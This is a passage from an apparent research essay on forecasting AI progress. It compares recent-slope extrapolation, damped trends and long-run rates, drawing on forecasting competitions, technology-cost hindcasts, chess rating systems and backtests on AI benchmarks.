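Both results assume that the scores are exact. An error in the latest score affects a forecast twice, because the forecast starts from that score and also uses it to calculate the slope. If the slope is calculated over m periods, the error changes a forecast t periods ahead by 1 + t/m times its size. For example, if the latest score is 3 points too high, the forecast for two periods ahead is 9 points too high with a one-period window and 4 points too high with a six-period window.

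An error in the score at the start of the window also shifts the forecast, by t/m times the size of the error. If measurement errors are independent and have variance u², they add u²[(1 + t/m)² + (t/m)²] to the variance of the forecast error. With u = 2 and a constant rate, the standard error of a two-period forecast rises from 6.5 to 7.1 points for the six-period window, from 8.0 to 9.2 for the two-period window and from 9.8 to 12.2 for the one-period window.

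Errors of this kind can be large in AI data. METR's largest corrections in March 2026 were a third of a doubling. If only the latest estimate in a series were too high by that much, extending the slope between the last two estimates would make the forecast for two periods ahead a full doubling too high.

### Exponential smoothing and the damped trend

A fixed window gives full weight to every change inside it and none to anything older. Exponential smoothing lets the weights fade gradually instead. Its simplest form keeps a running estimate of the level:

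new level = α × latest score + (1 − α) × old level

The forecast is this level at every horizon. With α = 0.5, the latest score has a weight of 50%, the one before it 25%, then 12.5%, and so on. With α = 1, the method is the no-change forecast. Simple smoothing suits series without a trend. On the invented benchmark, whose scores were 20, 21, 26, 32, 40 and 42, a starting level of 20 and α = 0.5 give a forecast of 37.9, which is below the current record of 42.

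Holt's method adds a smoothed trend. Hyndman, in *Forecasting in R*, gives the formulas:

new level = α × latest score + (1 − α) × (old level + old trend)

new trend = β × (new level − old level) + (1 − β) × old trend

forecast t periods ahead = level + t × trend

The invented scores have no measurement error, so α can be 1, which makes the level equal to the latest score. In this example, β is 0.5 and the trend starts at the first change, 1 point. The next change is 5, so the trend becomes 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3. The remaining changes of 6, 8 and 2 points bring it to 4.5, 6.25 and then 4.1. The forecast for the seventh score is 42 + 4.1 = 46.1, between the 44 forecast from the one-period slope and the 46.4 from the long-run rate.

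With α = 1, β plays the same role as the window length. A β of 1 gives the one-period slope, and a small β averages the slope over many periods. For the drifting rates in the table above, the best β is about 0.22 with q = 1 and 0.39 with q = 4. Gradually declining weights reduce the two-period standard error by only 2 to 3% compared with the best fixed window.

Holt's method still projects its trend forward indefinitely. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, noted that straight-line trends typically overshot at long horizons, and introduced a damping parameter φ to shrink the trend a little more with each period ahead:

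forecast t periods ahead = level + (φ + φ² + … + φᵗ) × trend

The updating formulas also multiply the old trend by φ wherever it appears. If φ is 1, this is Holt's method, and if φ is 0, there is no trend at all. Values in between are a compromise between no change and full extrapolation, as the forecasts for the invented benchmark show (again with α = 1 and β = 0.5):

| Periods ahead | No change (φ = 0) | Damped trend (φ = 0.8) | Full trend (φ = 1) |
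|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 44.6 | 46.1 |
| 3 | 42 | 48.4 | 54.4 |
| 10 | 42 | 53.7 | 83.3 |

The damped forecast never goes above 55.1. Its total future growth is φ/(1 − φ) times the current trend, or 4 times for φ = 0.8. Gardner (2015), in *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend*, describes a series as a string of segments, each with its own constant trend, and interprets this ratio as the average number of periods before the trend changes. The average is nine periods for φ = 0.9 but only one for φ = 0.5, and he considers it foolish to extrapolate any trend in the latter case.

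Damping towards zero makes sense if the next segment is as likely to fall as to rise. That may well be true of the demand for spare parts, which Gardner was forecasting for the US Navy when he developed the method, but an AI frontier's next segment will probably show growth too. The obvious alternative is to damp the recent slope towards the long-run rate. Suppose the recent slope is 10 points per period, the long-run rate is 4 and φ is 0.8. Over three periods, the long-run rate adds 12 points and the recent slope adds 30. The damped version adds 12 + (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512) × (10 − 4), or about 24.

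Armstrong, Green and Graefe recommended damping towards the long-term trend when the short-term trend points the other way. Gardner replies that he knows of no evidence for this. His counterexample is a product at the end of its growth phase, when the slowdown first looks like a short-term departure from the trend and damping back to the old trend makes the forecasts too high. By the same reasoning, the forecasts would be too low after a lasting speed-up. Who is right depends on whether the rate tends to return to its old average after it has moved. If it does, damping towards that average is right. If it has no such tendency, as in the drifting-rate model, the current estimate of the rate is the best guess for every future period and there is no reason to damp it.

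### A jump, a faster rate and an S-curve

Suppose that a capability index with no upper limit stands at 40 and has been rising by 4 points per period. In the next period it rises by 10. At least three things could have happened:

- The index made a one-off jump of 6 extra points, and the rate is still 4. In the random-walk model this is just a large shock.
- The rate has changed to 10 and will stay there.
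- A new technique has started to add to progress along an S-curve. Its contribution grows, peaks and runs out, say with 6, 8, 5 and 2 extra points in successive periods and nothing after that.

| Periods after the change began | One-off jump | Lasting change of rate | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 54 | 60 | 62 |
| 3 | 58 | 70 | 71 |
| 4 | 62 | 80 | 77 |
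| 6 | 70 | 100 | 85 |

After one period, all three series are at 50, so no statistical method can distinguish them using the scores alone. After three periods, the S-curve is only one point above the lasting change, and after six it is 15 points below.

Shocks make it harder to tell a jump from a lasting change. If s is 4, the 6-point gap between the two in the second period is only 1.5 times the size of a typical shock. A forecaster who picks whichever explanation is closer to the new score will be wrong 23% of the time. The error rate is still 7% after four more periods instead of one, which is two years with half-yearly data.

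S-curves are particularly hard to forecast because their ceiling is difficult to estimate from early data. For example, one S-curve might start at 1, nearly double each period at first, and have a ceiling of 100. After three periods it reaches 7.5, compared with 8 for unlimited doubling. After six periods it reaches 39, compared with 64. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023), a review of 25 studies, reports that growth curves nevertheless remain popular in technology forecasting.

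A forecaster who has seen only the rise from 40 to 50 must judge whether the faster rate will last from how often similar surges have lasted. If we ignore the S-curve and let p be the probability that the new rate lasts, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error adds 4 + 6p points per period. That is 7 points if the new rate is as likely to last as not. Putting all the weight on the recent slope would require near certainty that the new rate will last.

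### Choosing the break date afterwards

Old data can improve a forecast even when the forecaster knows that the rate has changed, and when. *Forecast Combination across Estimation Windows* (Pesaran and Pick, 2010) shows that the squared error one period ahead, in units of s², is 1 plus the squared bias from old data plus 1/n, where n is the length of the window. For a series with 24 past changes and s = 4, whose rate rose four periods ago, using only the four latest changes gives a typical error of 4.5 points. Using all 24 gives a typical error of 6.5 points if the rate rose from 4 to 10, but 4.4 if it rose only from 4 to 6. Using all the changes is better when the rise is less than 2.2 points.

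That threshold applies when the date of the break is known. *A near optimal test for structural breaks when forecasting* (Boot and Pick, 2017) finds that it can be up to three times as high when the forecaster must estimate the date from the same data. In this example, three times the threshold would be 6.6 points, which is more than the whole increase from 4 to 10.

Searching for the date of a break also makes the break look more convincing than it is. Suppose the rate stays at 4, and the shocks are normally distributed with s = 4. The chance that a given period's gain exceeds 10.6 points is 5%. Such a gain would be fairly good evidence of a change if the forecaster had chosen that period in advance, perhaps because a new kind of model was due. But over 20 periods, the chance that at least one gain exceeds 10.6 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A forecaster who finds the largest gain on the chart and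 then tests for a break at that date will therefore usually find one, even though the rate hasn't changed. A fair test has to allow for all the dates that the forecaster would have accepted.

The search also exaggerates the new rate. With the same constant rate of 4, a forecaster who only compares the one-period and two-period slopes and keeps the steeper one will choose a slope that averages 5.1. Trying more windows or start dates increases the overestimate.

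Statisticians have tests that correct for having searched the data for a break, but a break can pass such a test and still be too small to be worth modelling. On a large set of US economic series, Boot and Pick found that a standard test flagged two to three times as many breaks as mattered for forecasting.

Pesaran and Pick instead make a forecast with each of many windows and average the forecasts, which requires no break date. In their calculations with 100 observations, averaging raises the squared error by only about 0.01 s² compared with using all the data if the rate never changed, and lowers it by about 0.34 s² if the rate changed by one s ten periods ago. They also simulated estimating a break date and using only the data after it. Averaging did better by 0.11 to 0.16 s² for changes of up to 0.75 s, but estimating the date did better for changes of one s.

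On the invented benchmark, the five possible windows, from shortest to longest, give slopes of 2, 5, 5.3, 5.25 and 4.4 points per period. Their average is 4.4, which happens to equal the long-run rate.

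## Evidence from forecasting competitions, technology costs and game ratings

The value of a recent trend for forecasting depends on how noisy progress is and how often its rate changes. A dozen data points from an AI benchmark are too few to estimate either. Researchers in other fields have had far more data for choosing between a recent trend and a stable baseline. Business forecasters have compared simple rules on 100,000 time series, other researchers have tested trend extrapolation on the costs of dozens of technologies, and designers of chess ratings have had to decide how much weight to give recent games.

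### The M3 and M4 competitions

Spyros Makridakis, a forecasting researcher, has run a series of contests called the M competitions. The organisers publish the early part of many time series, keep the rest secret, and score entrants' forecasts of it. M3, whose results appeared in 2000, used 3,003 series. *The M4 Competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) compared 61 methods on 100,000 series.

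*Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition* (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2019) describes the competition's data, which comprise 23,000 yearly, 24,000 quarterly and 48,000 monthly series, plus weekly, daily and hourly ones. The series come from fields such as finance, industry and demography. They had no names or dates, so entrants could not use knowledge of the subject. Entrants had to forecast yearly series six years ahead and monthly series 18 months ahead.

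M4 scored forecasts on two measures. The first, sMAPE, divides each miss by the average of the forecast and the true value. If the true value is 100, a forecast of 90 scores 10.5% and a forecast of 110 scores 9.5%, so the measure is kinder to forecasts that are too high. The second, MASE, divides the average miss by the average size of past changes. If a yearly series typically moved by 4 points a year and the forecasts miss by 6, the MASE is 1.5. The organisers divided each method's result on both measures by the result of a no-change forecast and averaged the two ratios. A combined score below 1 therefore means an improvement on no change. (For seasonal data, the no-change forecast also allows for the usual seasonal pattern.)

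These are the M4 results for some of the simplest methods:

| Method | Trend it projects | sMAPE, yearly series | MASE, yearly series | Combined score, yearly series | Combined score, all series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | None | 16.3 | 3.97 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Simple smoothing | None | 16.4 | 3.98 | 1.003 | 0.975 |
| Holt | Full | 16.4 | 3.55 | 0.947 | 0.971 |
| Damped trend | Fading | 15.2 | 3.38 | 0.890 | 0.907 |
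| Average of the last three | Partial | 14.8 | 3.28 | 0.867 | 0.898 |
| Theta | Half | 14.6 | 3.38 | 0.872 | 0.897 |

Holt's method, which projects the full trend, improved on a no-change forecast by only 3% overall. On yearly series it did no better by sMAPE, even though that measure favours high forecasts and most of these series grow. Damping the trend raised the overall improvement to 9%. Averaging the damped forecast with no-trend and full-trend forecasts did slightly better still. In M3, the average also beat the damped trend, which beat Holt's method.

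University of Nicosia's *The M competitions and their far reaching contributions* reports that none of the six pure machine-learning entries in M4 beat the simple average and only one beat the no-change forecast. These methods are more flexible than the formulas above, so they could in principle have found patterns in recent changes that the formulas miss.

The competition did not directly test a recent slope against the long-run rate. The closest comparison is between the damped trend, which updates its slope as new data arrive, and Theta, which takes its slope from the whole history. Theta was 1 to 2% better on the combined score, but the two were level on yearly series by MASE. They also project different fractions of their slopes, so the small difference between them can't be attributed to the age of the data alone. Castle and colleagues also found that the ranking of methods can change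 when they are tested on a different stretch of the same series.

### Why half a trend did well

Theta had the lowest sMAPE in M3, but its inventors explained it in several pages of algebra, and it was not obvious why it worked. *Unmasking the Theta method* (Hyndman and Billah, 2001) showed that Theta's forecasts are the same as those from simple exponential smoothing with a constant drift added.

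The drift is half the slope of a straight line fitted to the whole series. The Theta method subtracts half of the line's rise from the data, smooths the result, projects it forward as a flat line, and adds the half-rise back. On the invented benchmark with scores of 20, 21, 26, 32, 40 and 42, the fitted line rises by 4.9 points per period, so the drift is 2.5. If the smoothing puts all its weight on the latest score, the forecast is 44.5 one period ahead and 49.4 three periods ahead.

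Theta therefore uses recent data for the level and old data for the slope. Castle and colleagues built an even simpler version. It replaces the fitted line with the average of all past changes, which is the long-run rate, and halves that average. They call the method simple but effective and the halving arbitrary. "Dampen trends" is the first of five principles they draw from the competitions and their own research.

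AI forecasters shouldn't copy the halving without checking that their data are similar. If the true rate is r, the alternative is no growth, and the slope comes from m changes with shocks of typical size s, the fraction of the estimated slope that minimises the expected squared error is

best fraction = r² / (r² + s²/m)

With s = 4 and six changes, the best fraction rises from 0.19 when the true rate is 0.8 points per period to 0.5 at 1.6 and 0.88 at 4.4. A fraction of one half is about right for a mix of business series in which some have a strong trend and many have almost none.

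The AI frontier has a much clearer trend. Ho and colleagues gave a confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67 units for its yearly rise on their index. Taken at face value, that interval implies that the best fraction of the trend to keep is 99%. If the true uncertainty were three times as large, the fraction would still be about 91%. The M competitions therefore give little reason to halve a long-run rate of AI progress, but they do give a reason to shrink a slope from the last few months towards that rate, because the recent slope is far less certain.

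### Technology costs

Records of technology costs are a closer match to AI, because most show sustained improvement over ten years or more. Farmer and Lafond, whose random-walk model the previous section used, started with 66 technologies in chemistry, energy, computer hardware, consumer goods, food and genomics, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. DNA sequencing costs fell fastest, by an average of about 57% a year, and milk costs fell by about 2% a year.

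Farmer and Lafond ran a backtest, which they call hindcasting. For each past year, they averaged the last five yearly changes in the logarithm of the cost and extended that rate from the latest cost, up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts. To put all the technologies on one scale, they divided each error by the size of a typical shock in the same five years of data. Many of the forecasts overlap, so they amount to far fewer than 6,391 independent tests. To account for this, Farmer and Lafond simulated thousands of datasets of the same shape and checked whether the real errors fell within the simulated range.

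Squared errors grew with the horizon much as the constant-rate model predicts, in proportion to t + t²/m for a forecast t years ahead based on m past changes. With m = 5, this expression is 1.2 at one year, 30 at ten years and 100 at twenty. A typical error grows with the square root of the expression, so it is about five times as large at ten years as at one, and about nine times as large at twenty.

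The squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. Farmer and Lafond could match them by assuming a correlation of about 0.45 between shocks in neighbouring years, so that an unusually good year tends to be followed by another. This is weaker support for following recent progress than the 0.45 figure suggests. The individual series imply a correlation of only about 0.24, though these estimates are very rough because the series are often only 15 or 20 years long. Changes in the underlying rate, which the model leaves out, may account for some of the extra error. Part of the correlation may also be an artefact of the data, because many of the yearly figures are averages over the year, and averaging a random walk makes neighbouring changes correlated.

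Farmer and Lafond also tried to use the correlation to improve forecasts. In their model, part of an unexpected gain repeats in the following year only. If progress in one year was 10 points better than expected, a forecaster using their matched value would add 6.3 points to the progress forecast for the following year and nothing for later years. The adjustment reduced the squared error by only a few percent one year ahead and by less at longer horizons. Short-lived momentum in technology costs therefore makes forecasts less certain, but accounting for it barely improves their accuracy.

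#### Long and short windows

The most relevant result for AI is that forecast errors fell as the window grew. Farmer and Lafond repeated the test with windows of 4, 8, 12 and 16 years, and the longest did best. Errors fell roughly as they should if each technology improves at a constant rate. Results were similar with windows of up to 35 years, though only five technologies had enough data.

Only part of this improvement comes from better forecasts. The errors were divided by an estimate of the typical shock, and a longer window makes that estimate more accurate too. If shocks are independent, lengthening the window from 4 years to 16 cuts the normalised squared error at a ten-year horizon by a factor of 5.6. The better estimate of shock size contributes a factor of 2.6, and the better forecast contributes 2.2. The longer window reduces the typical forecast error by 32% at ten years but only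 8% at one year, so a short window loses little accuracy when forecasting technology costs one year ahead.

The choice of technologies also involved some hindsight. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13, including nuclear power, crude oil and corn. They identified these from the full record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. Leaving out technologies whose improvement stalled or reversed makes extrapolation look more reliable than it was, and may favour long windows in particular. The remaining series still contain breaks, but Farmer and Lafond conclude that these are not large and common enough to ruin the forecasts.

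The same data support the use of recent levels. Farmer and Lafond start each forecast from the latest cost, while an ordinary trend forecast starts from the fitted line, even if the latest cost is well above or below it. Starting from the latest cost was more accurate on average, especially at short horizons. A forecaster can therefore treat the latest surprise as a permanent change in the level without assuming that it will happen again every year.

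*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts that extrapolate a technology's past costs over time with forecasts from Wright's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Wright's law was only slightly more accurate, even though it also uses production data. When one method made a large error, the other usually made a similar one in the same direction.

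#### From costs to AI capability

It isn't clear what a 16-year window corresponds to in AI. If the pace of AI progress is about as stable from year to year as that of other technologies, three or four years of benchmark scores are far too few to discard any. If a generation of AI models is more comparable to a decade in the chemical industry, rates could change within a year or two, and the best window might be shorter than the available history. We can't tell from the cost data which is right, but given those data, the burden of proof is on anyone who wants to discard most of a short series.

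They also suggest that AI forecasts should have wide error bars. Among the 53 technologies, those that improved faster tended to have larger shocks. Farmer and Lafond fitted a line that puts the typical yearly shock at 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement, both in natural logarithms. A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows by 1.19 a year in those units, which would imply a typical shock of 0.92, or 1.3 doublings. This is only a rough guide, because none of the 53 technologies improved that fast and a time horizon is not a cost. But if it is even approximately right, a year in which time horizons grew by 3 doublings instead of the usual 1.7 would not be unusual, and would be weak evidence of a new trend.

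### Ratings that change over time

Chess players improve, decline and take breaks, so a rating system has to decide how quickly old games lose their relevance. The basic Elo system has no measure of how uncertain a rating is. Mark Glickman's Glicko system adds one, called the rating deviation, which shrinks when a player competes and grows while the player is away. If it starts at D and grows for t months, it becomes

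new deviation = √(D² + c²t)

where c sets how fast strength tends to change. With c = 20, a deviation of 50 grows to 85 after a year without games. The next results then count for more. A win against an equally rated opponent whose strength is well known adds about 7 points if the winner's deviation is 50 and about 20 points if it is 85.

Rémi Coulom's whole-history rating estimates how each player's strength changes over time. It treats strength as a random walk and finds the paths that best fit all the games while avoiding improbably large jumps. Later results can therefore change earlier ratings. If a newcomer you beat in March turns out by June to be very strong, your rating for March goes up. The revised ratings are useful for studying past strength, but a backtest of a forecast made in March has to use the rating as calculated in March.

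Both systems give extra weight to recent results when estimating a player's current strength, but neither projects a trend. In both, strength is as likely to fall as to rise, so the forecast for next year is today's estimate. If they predict games better than a career average does, this supports using a recent level but doesn't show that extending a recent improvement would help.

A 2010 Kaggle contest tested rating systems on real chess games. Sismanis (2010), *How I won the "Chess Ratings — Elo vs the Rest of the World" Competition*, describes the winning entry, Elo++. The data covered more than 73,000 games between about 8,000 players. Entrants saw the results for the first 100 months and had to predict about 8,000 games from the next five. They could check their progress on a public leaderboard based on 20% of those games, but the other 80% determined the winner.

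Elo++ gives each game a weight of (month/100)². A game in month 100 has a weight of 1, compared with about 0.5 in month 71, 0.25 in month 50 and 0.01 in month 10. This is a fairly gentle preference for recent results, since games from almost two and a half years before the end still count about half as much as the latest ones. Sismanis reports that these weights worked best in his experiments and that he did not need to discard any old games.

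Sismanis gives most of the credit for winning to the way Elo++ pulls each player's rating towards the average rating of that player's opponents, rather than to its recency weights. It does this because people usually play in tournaments against others of similar strength. The rating of a player with few games stays close to that average until there is enough evidence to move it away. Sismanis does not report how well Elo++ would have done without the recency weights, so we can't tell from his win how much they contributed.

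Many of the other entries overfitted the limited data, scoring very well on the public leaderboard and then badly on the games used for final scoring. Sismanis considered giving each player more than one rating but decided that this would make overfitting worse. A separate slope for each player would carry the same risk, although, as he notes, young players improve quickly, and a system without slopes will tend to lag behind them.

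Evidence from chess ratings applies less well to AI than evidence from technology costs does. A chess player's skill changes over decades, while a fixed version of an AI model stays the same until its developer replaces it, so there is no reason to give the model's latest games more weight than its earlier ones unless the judges or prompts have changed. The frontier moves because new models enter the ratings, and none of these rating systems is designed to predict their arrival.

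An AI developer would be a better match for a chess player, because its strength changes with each release. A forecaster could estimate a current level and a slope for each developer and pull both towards the average for the field, as Elo++ does with its ratings. But a developer may release only a few major models a year, so its estimated slope would have to depend mostly on data from other developers.

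## Backtests of extrapolation models on AI benchmarks

Business series and technology costs give only indirect evidence about AI, so several research groups have run backtests on AI benchmarks. The early work tried to predict scores from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (Owen, 2024) found that compute predicts a model's overall score on a large collection of tasks but not its score on a single task. *Observational scaling laws and the predictability of language model performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that a single underlying factor accounts for about 80% of the variation in models' benchmark scores. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) built on both results and tested how well such methods predict the scores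 of frontier models.

### From release dates to benchmark scores

Pimpale and colleagues compared six methods of predicting a benchmark score from a model's release date or training compute. Two methods predict the score directly. The other four first predict a general measure of ability, either the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena or a factor like the one Ruan and colleagues found, and then convert that measure into a score.

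To forecast benchmark scores using Elo, for example, they fit a straight line over time to the ratings of models that set a record. Then they fit an S-curve that gives the benchmark score for each rating. They use all the models for the S-curve, because they expect a given rating to imply the same score whether or not the model set a record. To make a forecast, they read the future rating off the line and the matching score off the curve.

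In an invented example, the best rating is 1300 and rises by 100 points a year, and the S-curve gives scores of 27% at 1200, 50% at 1300, 73% at 1400, 88% at 1500 and 95% at 1600. The forecasts for the next three years are then 73%, 88% and 95%. A straight line through last year's score and this year's would give 73%, 96% and an impossible 119%. The two-step method projects steady progress in ability but lets scores level off near the benchmark's ceiling.

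The backtest used 38 models and six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which cover instruction following, mathematics, science questions and other reasoning. Pimpale and colleagues sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size and ran an expanding-window test, adding one group at a time to the fitting data and predicting the next. They rebuilt the benchmark factor each time from earlier data and left out the benchmark they were predicting. These are the RMSEs for record-setting models, on a scale where a perfect score is 1:

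| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from release date | Starting from compute |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.125 | 0.119 |
| Through Elo | 0.095 | 0.197 |
| Through the benchmark factor | 0.082 | 0.105 |

The best route, from date through the benchmark factor, had a typical error of about 8 percentage points. The worst, from compute through Elo, had a typical error of about 20 points, even though the relation between compute and Elo was close to linear (R² of at least 0.91). The ranking of the routes is uncertain because each group contains only nine or ten models, few of which set records.

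Some of the test windows were only two months long, so the backtest is a weak test of the slope. In a separate test, Pimpale and colleagues gave the S-curve each model's actual ability instead of a forecast of it. The RMSE was 0.068 with the benchmark factor and 0.080 with Elo, not much lower than the 0.082 and 0.095 in the table. The comparison is rough because the separate test covered all models, not just the frontier. But it suggests that most of the error came from converting ability into scores, and little from extending the line by a few months.

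The backtest also doesn't settle any of the three claims about trends. It doesn't include a no-change forecast, and it fits every route to the whole available history, so it only compares different versions of the long-run rate.

### How the forecasts for January 2026 turned out

Pimpale and colleagues' published forecasts can be tested against a forecast of no change. They predicted Elo from date, then benchmark scores from Elo, because developers had stopped publishing compute figures for most frontier models. They applied this method to three benchmarks for AI agents. SWE-bench Verified uses real software bugs, Cybench uses tasks from professional cybersecurity contests, and RE-Bench uses machine-learning research problems, with scores scaled so that human experts score 1.

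They made two forecasts for each of SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, one for models running in a simple agent program with little tuning and one for the best public set-ups. The difference matters a lot, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in their simple program and 62% in the best public set-up. They forecast that by January 2026 simple agents would reach 54% on SWE-bench Verified and 55% on Cybench, and the best set-ups would reach 87% and 66%. For RE-Bench they made a single forecast of 0.73, based on agents that METR had not tuned much.

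Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the best scores at the end of 2024 and 2025. These scores come from heavily tuned agents, so we can compare them only with the forecasts for the best set-ups and, less fairly, with the RE-Bench forecast.

| Benchmark | No change (end of 2024) | Forecast for January 2026 | Best score at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 87% | 80.9% |
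| Cybench | 35% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 0.73 | 1.13 |

The trend forecast was more accurate than a no-change forecast on all three benchmarks. It missed by 6 points instead of 26 on SWE-bench Verified, by 16 instead of 47 on Cybench, and by 0.40 instead of 0.52 on RE-Bench. OpenAI had already announced a score of 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified for its unreleased model o3 in December 2024. A no-change forecast starting from that score misses by 9 points, still more than the trend forecast's 6. These results are decent support for the weakest claim, that using some trend is better than using none, although three benchmarks in one year are far from three independent tests.

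The errors are weaker evidence on whether a recent slope would have forecast better than the long-run rate. A steeper line would have improved the forecasts for Cybench and RE-Bench but worsened the one for SWE-bench Verified. On RE-Bench, Pimpale and colleagues expected agents to match the expert score around December 2026, and agents did so at least a year earlier. Their 95% interval included the actual date, but it spanned nearly eight years, from August 2025 to May 2033, so this is only weak evidence that the forecast was accurate. The final RE-Bench score also comes from only five of the seven tasks.

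The SWE-bench Verified result is harder to interpret because the benchmark has faults. Epoch AI cites estimates that 5 to 10% of the benchmark's problems are flawed. In a later audit, from February 2026, OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions, which is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%. Pimpale and colleagues' S-curve assumes that a perfect model scores 100%, so such flaws would make their forecast too high even if they had predicted ability correctly. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises their scores.

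A no-change forecast can be much harder to beat over short periods. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tests forecasts of the best score reached so far within a single run, which, like a frontier, can never fall. It compares three language models and LC-PFN, a neural network built to extrapolate learning curves, with a forecast that repeats the latest value. Their skill scores relative to that forecast, across eight data sources, were −0.11 for GPT-5.6 Sol, −0.05 for Claude Opus 5, −0.16 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and −0.08 for LC-PFN. All four intervals include zero, so none was clearly better or worse than no change. One reason for the poor results is that the language models predicted gains during stretches when the best score stayed flat.

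### Holding the ceiling fixed for a given compute

Few researchers can still run compute-based backtests on frontier AI systems. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) audited a sample of AI systems and found no training-compute estimate for 19 of the 27 closed ones, including every closed release from 2026. Only seven systems in the sample had both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon.

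Open-weight models, which anyone can download and test, are better documented. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used thousands of them to estimate a ceiling for each amount of training compute, the score that 98% of models stay below. They divided the models into four periods, the last ending in March 2025, three of which lasted a quarter of a year. They fitted the ceiling to one period's models and counted how many of the next period's models exceeded it. If the ceiling had not changed, 2% should exceed it.

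On four of the six benchmarks, the share of models below the ceiling stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. This is a loose tolerance, because a shortfall of two points would mean that 4% of new models exceeded the ceiling, twice as many as expected. Too many new models exceeded the ceiling on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, and to a lesser extent on a test of instruction following. Zhang and colleagues then tested about 2,400 more models, released up to March 2026. The old ceilings mostly held, except on MATH Level 5, where scores rose mainly among models with the most compute.

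This is in effect a test of a no-change forecast for the relation between compute and scores. Where the relation holds, the best scores can rise only if developers use more compute. A forecaster would then need to predict compute, and the recent trend in scores would be useful mainly for estimating how fast compute is growing. On hard maths, a no-change forecast of the ceiling was too low, so allowing for some continued improvement would have helped. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether to estimate that improvement from the latest quarter or from a longer period.

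Their results also show that the curve that fits past data best may not forecast best. A step function, with a separate ceiling for each range of compute, had the smallest calibration error in the fitting period, at 1.7 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for an S-curve. In the following period, the step function's error rose to 2.8 points and the S-curve's to 2.2.

### One trend line or two

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is the closest test of the main dispute, because it compares a single long-run trend line with a separate line for newer models. It covers four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an Epoch AI index built from several maths benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2. In WeirdML, a model has five attempts to submit working machine-learning code, without outside tools.

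Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a single straight line, which is a version of the long-run rate. Another fitted separate lines to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to all other models, allowing both a sudden jump and a change of slope. A third could bend once, at a date chosen from the data. The other five could curve upwards, ranging from a line with a slight logarithmic bend to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

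Epoch AI ran the comparison as an expanding-window test, which for the ECI started with data up to June 2024. It calculated RMSEs at several horizons but chose six months as the main one in advance, so it couldn't later pick the horizon that gave the most striking result. It also prepared the data in four ways, including one that fills in the days between releases so that a burst of releases doesn't count as faster progress. The broad conclusions were the same with all four.

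The separate lines had the smallest errors on the ECI, the time horizon and the maths index. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. A single line was best on WeirdML. Epoch AI suggests this is because developers haven't aimed their recent training at tasks like these, but it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect.

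This is the best evidence so far that a slope from recent data can beat the long-run rate on AI benchmarks. But the reasoning line uses all the data since the first reasoning models, and none of the eight curves extends the slope of the last three or six months. The result therefore supports discarding data from before a real break, but it is not evidence for extrapolating from only the latest few releases.

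The size of the advantage is less clear. In its written report, Epoch AI ranks the curves without giving their errors and says that several of the upward-bending curves also did well on each measure. Epoch AI checked the ranking by removing one model or one block of data at a time and recording which curve then came first, but it describes this as an approximate technique, not a formal test.

The three favourable results are also not fully independent. The period from June 2024 to April 2026 contains fewer than four separate six-month windows and only one break in the trend. The ECI and the maths index share some benchmarks, and all three measures include many of the same models. If reasoning models had caused a single jump followed by a return to the old pace, a backtest on another measure of the same models would probably have shown that pattern too.

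The test data also differ from what a forecaster would have had at the time. Epoch AI used version 1.1 of METR's time horizons, which METR introduced in January 2026. Costa estimates from seven systems measured on both versions that one doubling on the old version corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.39). A forecaster in 2025 would therefore have seen slower growth than the backtest data show. This affects the fitted slopes more than the ranking of the curves, unless the new tasks stretched the scale unevenly.

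### Could a forecaster have chosen the split in advance?

A forecaster in June 2024 couldn't have fitted a line to reasoning models, because the first ones, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, didn't come out until September. A useful backtest would measure how soon after that a line fitted to reasoning models would have forecast better than the old line.

A rough test is possible with a later edition of the ECI, in which Epoch AI puts o1-mini at 136.6 in September 2024 and o1 at 142.7 in December. That is a new rate of 23 points a year, compared with Epoch AI's old rate of only 6 for non-reasoning models. Projected from o1 to April 2025, when OpenAI released o3, the new rate gives a score of 150.2 and the old rate gives 144.6. o3 scored 147.1, slightly closer to the old rate's projection. But after Gemini 2.5 Pro came out at the end of March 2025, a line through all three reasoning models had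 a slope of about 14.5 points a year, very close to the 14 that Epoch AI calculates from the much longer series up to 2026.

In this example, a forecaster who treated reasoning models as a new series would have had an accurate slope estimate within about seven months. But the estimate used only three points, so its accuracy was partly luck, and a single disappointing release could have made the slope much lower. The forecaster would also have needed a reason to expect the faster pace to last.

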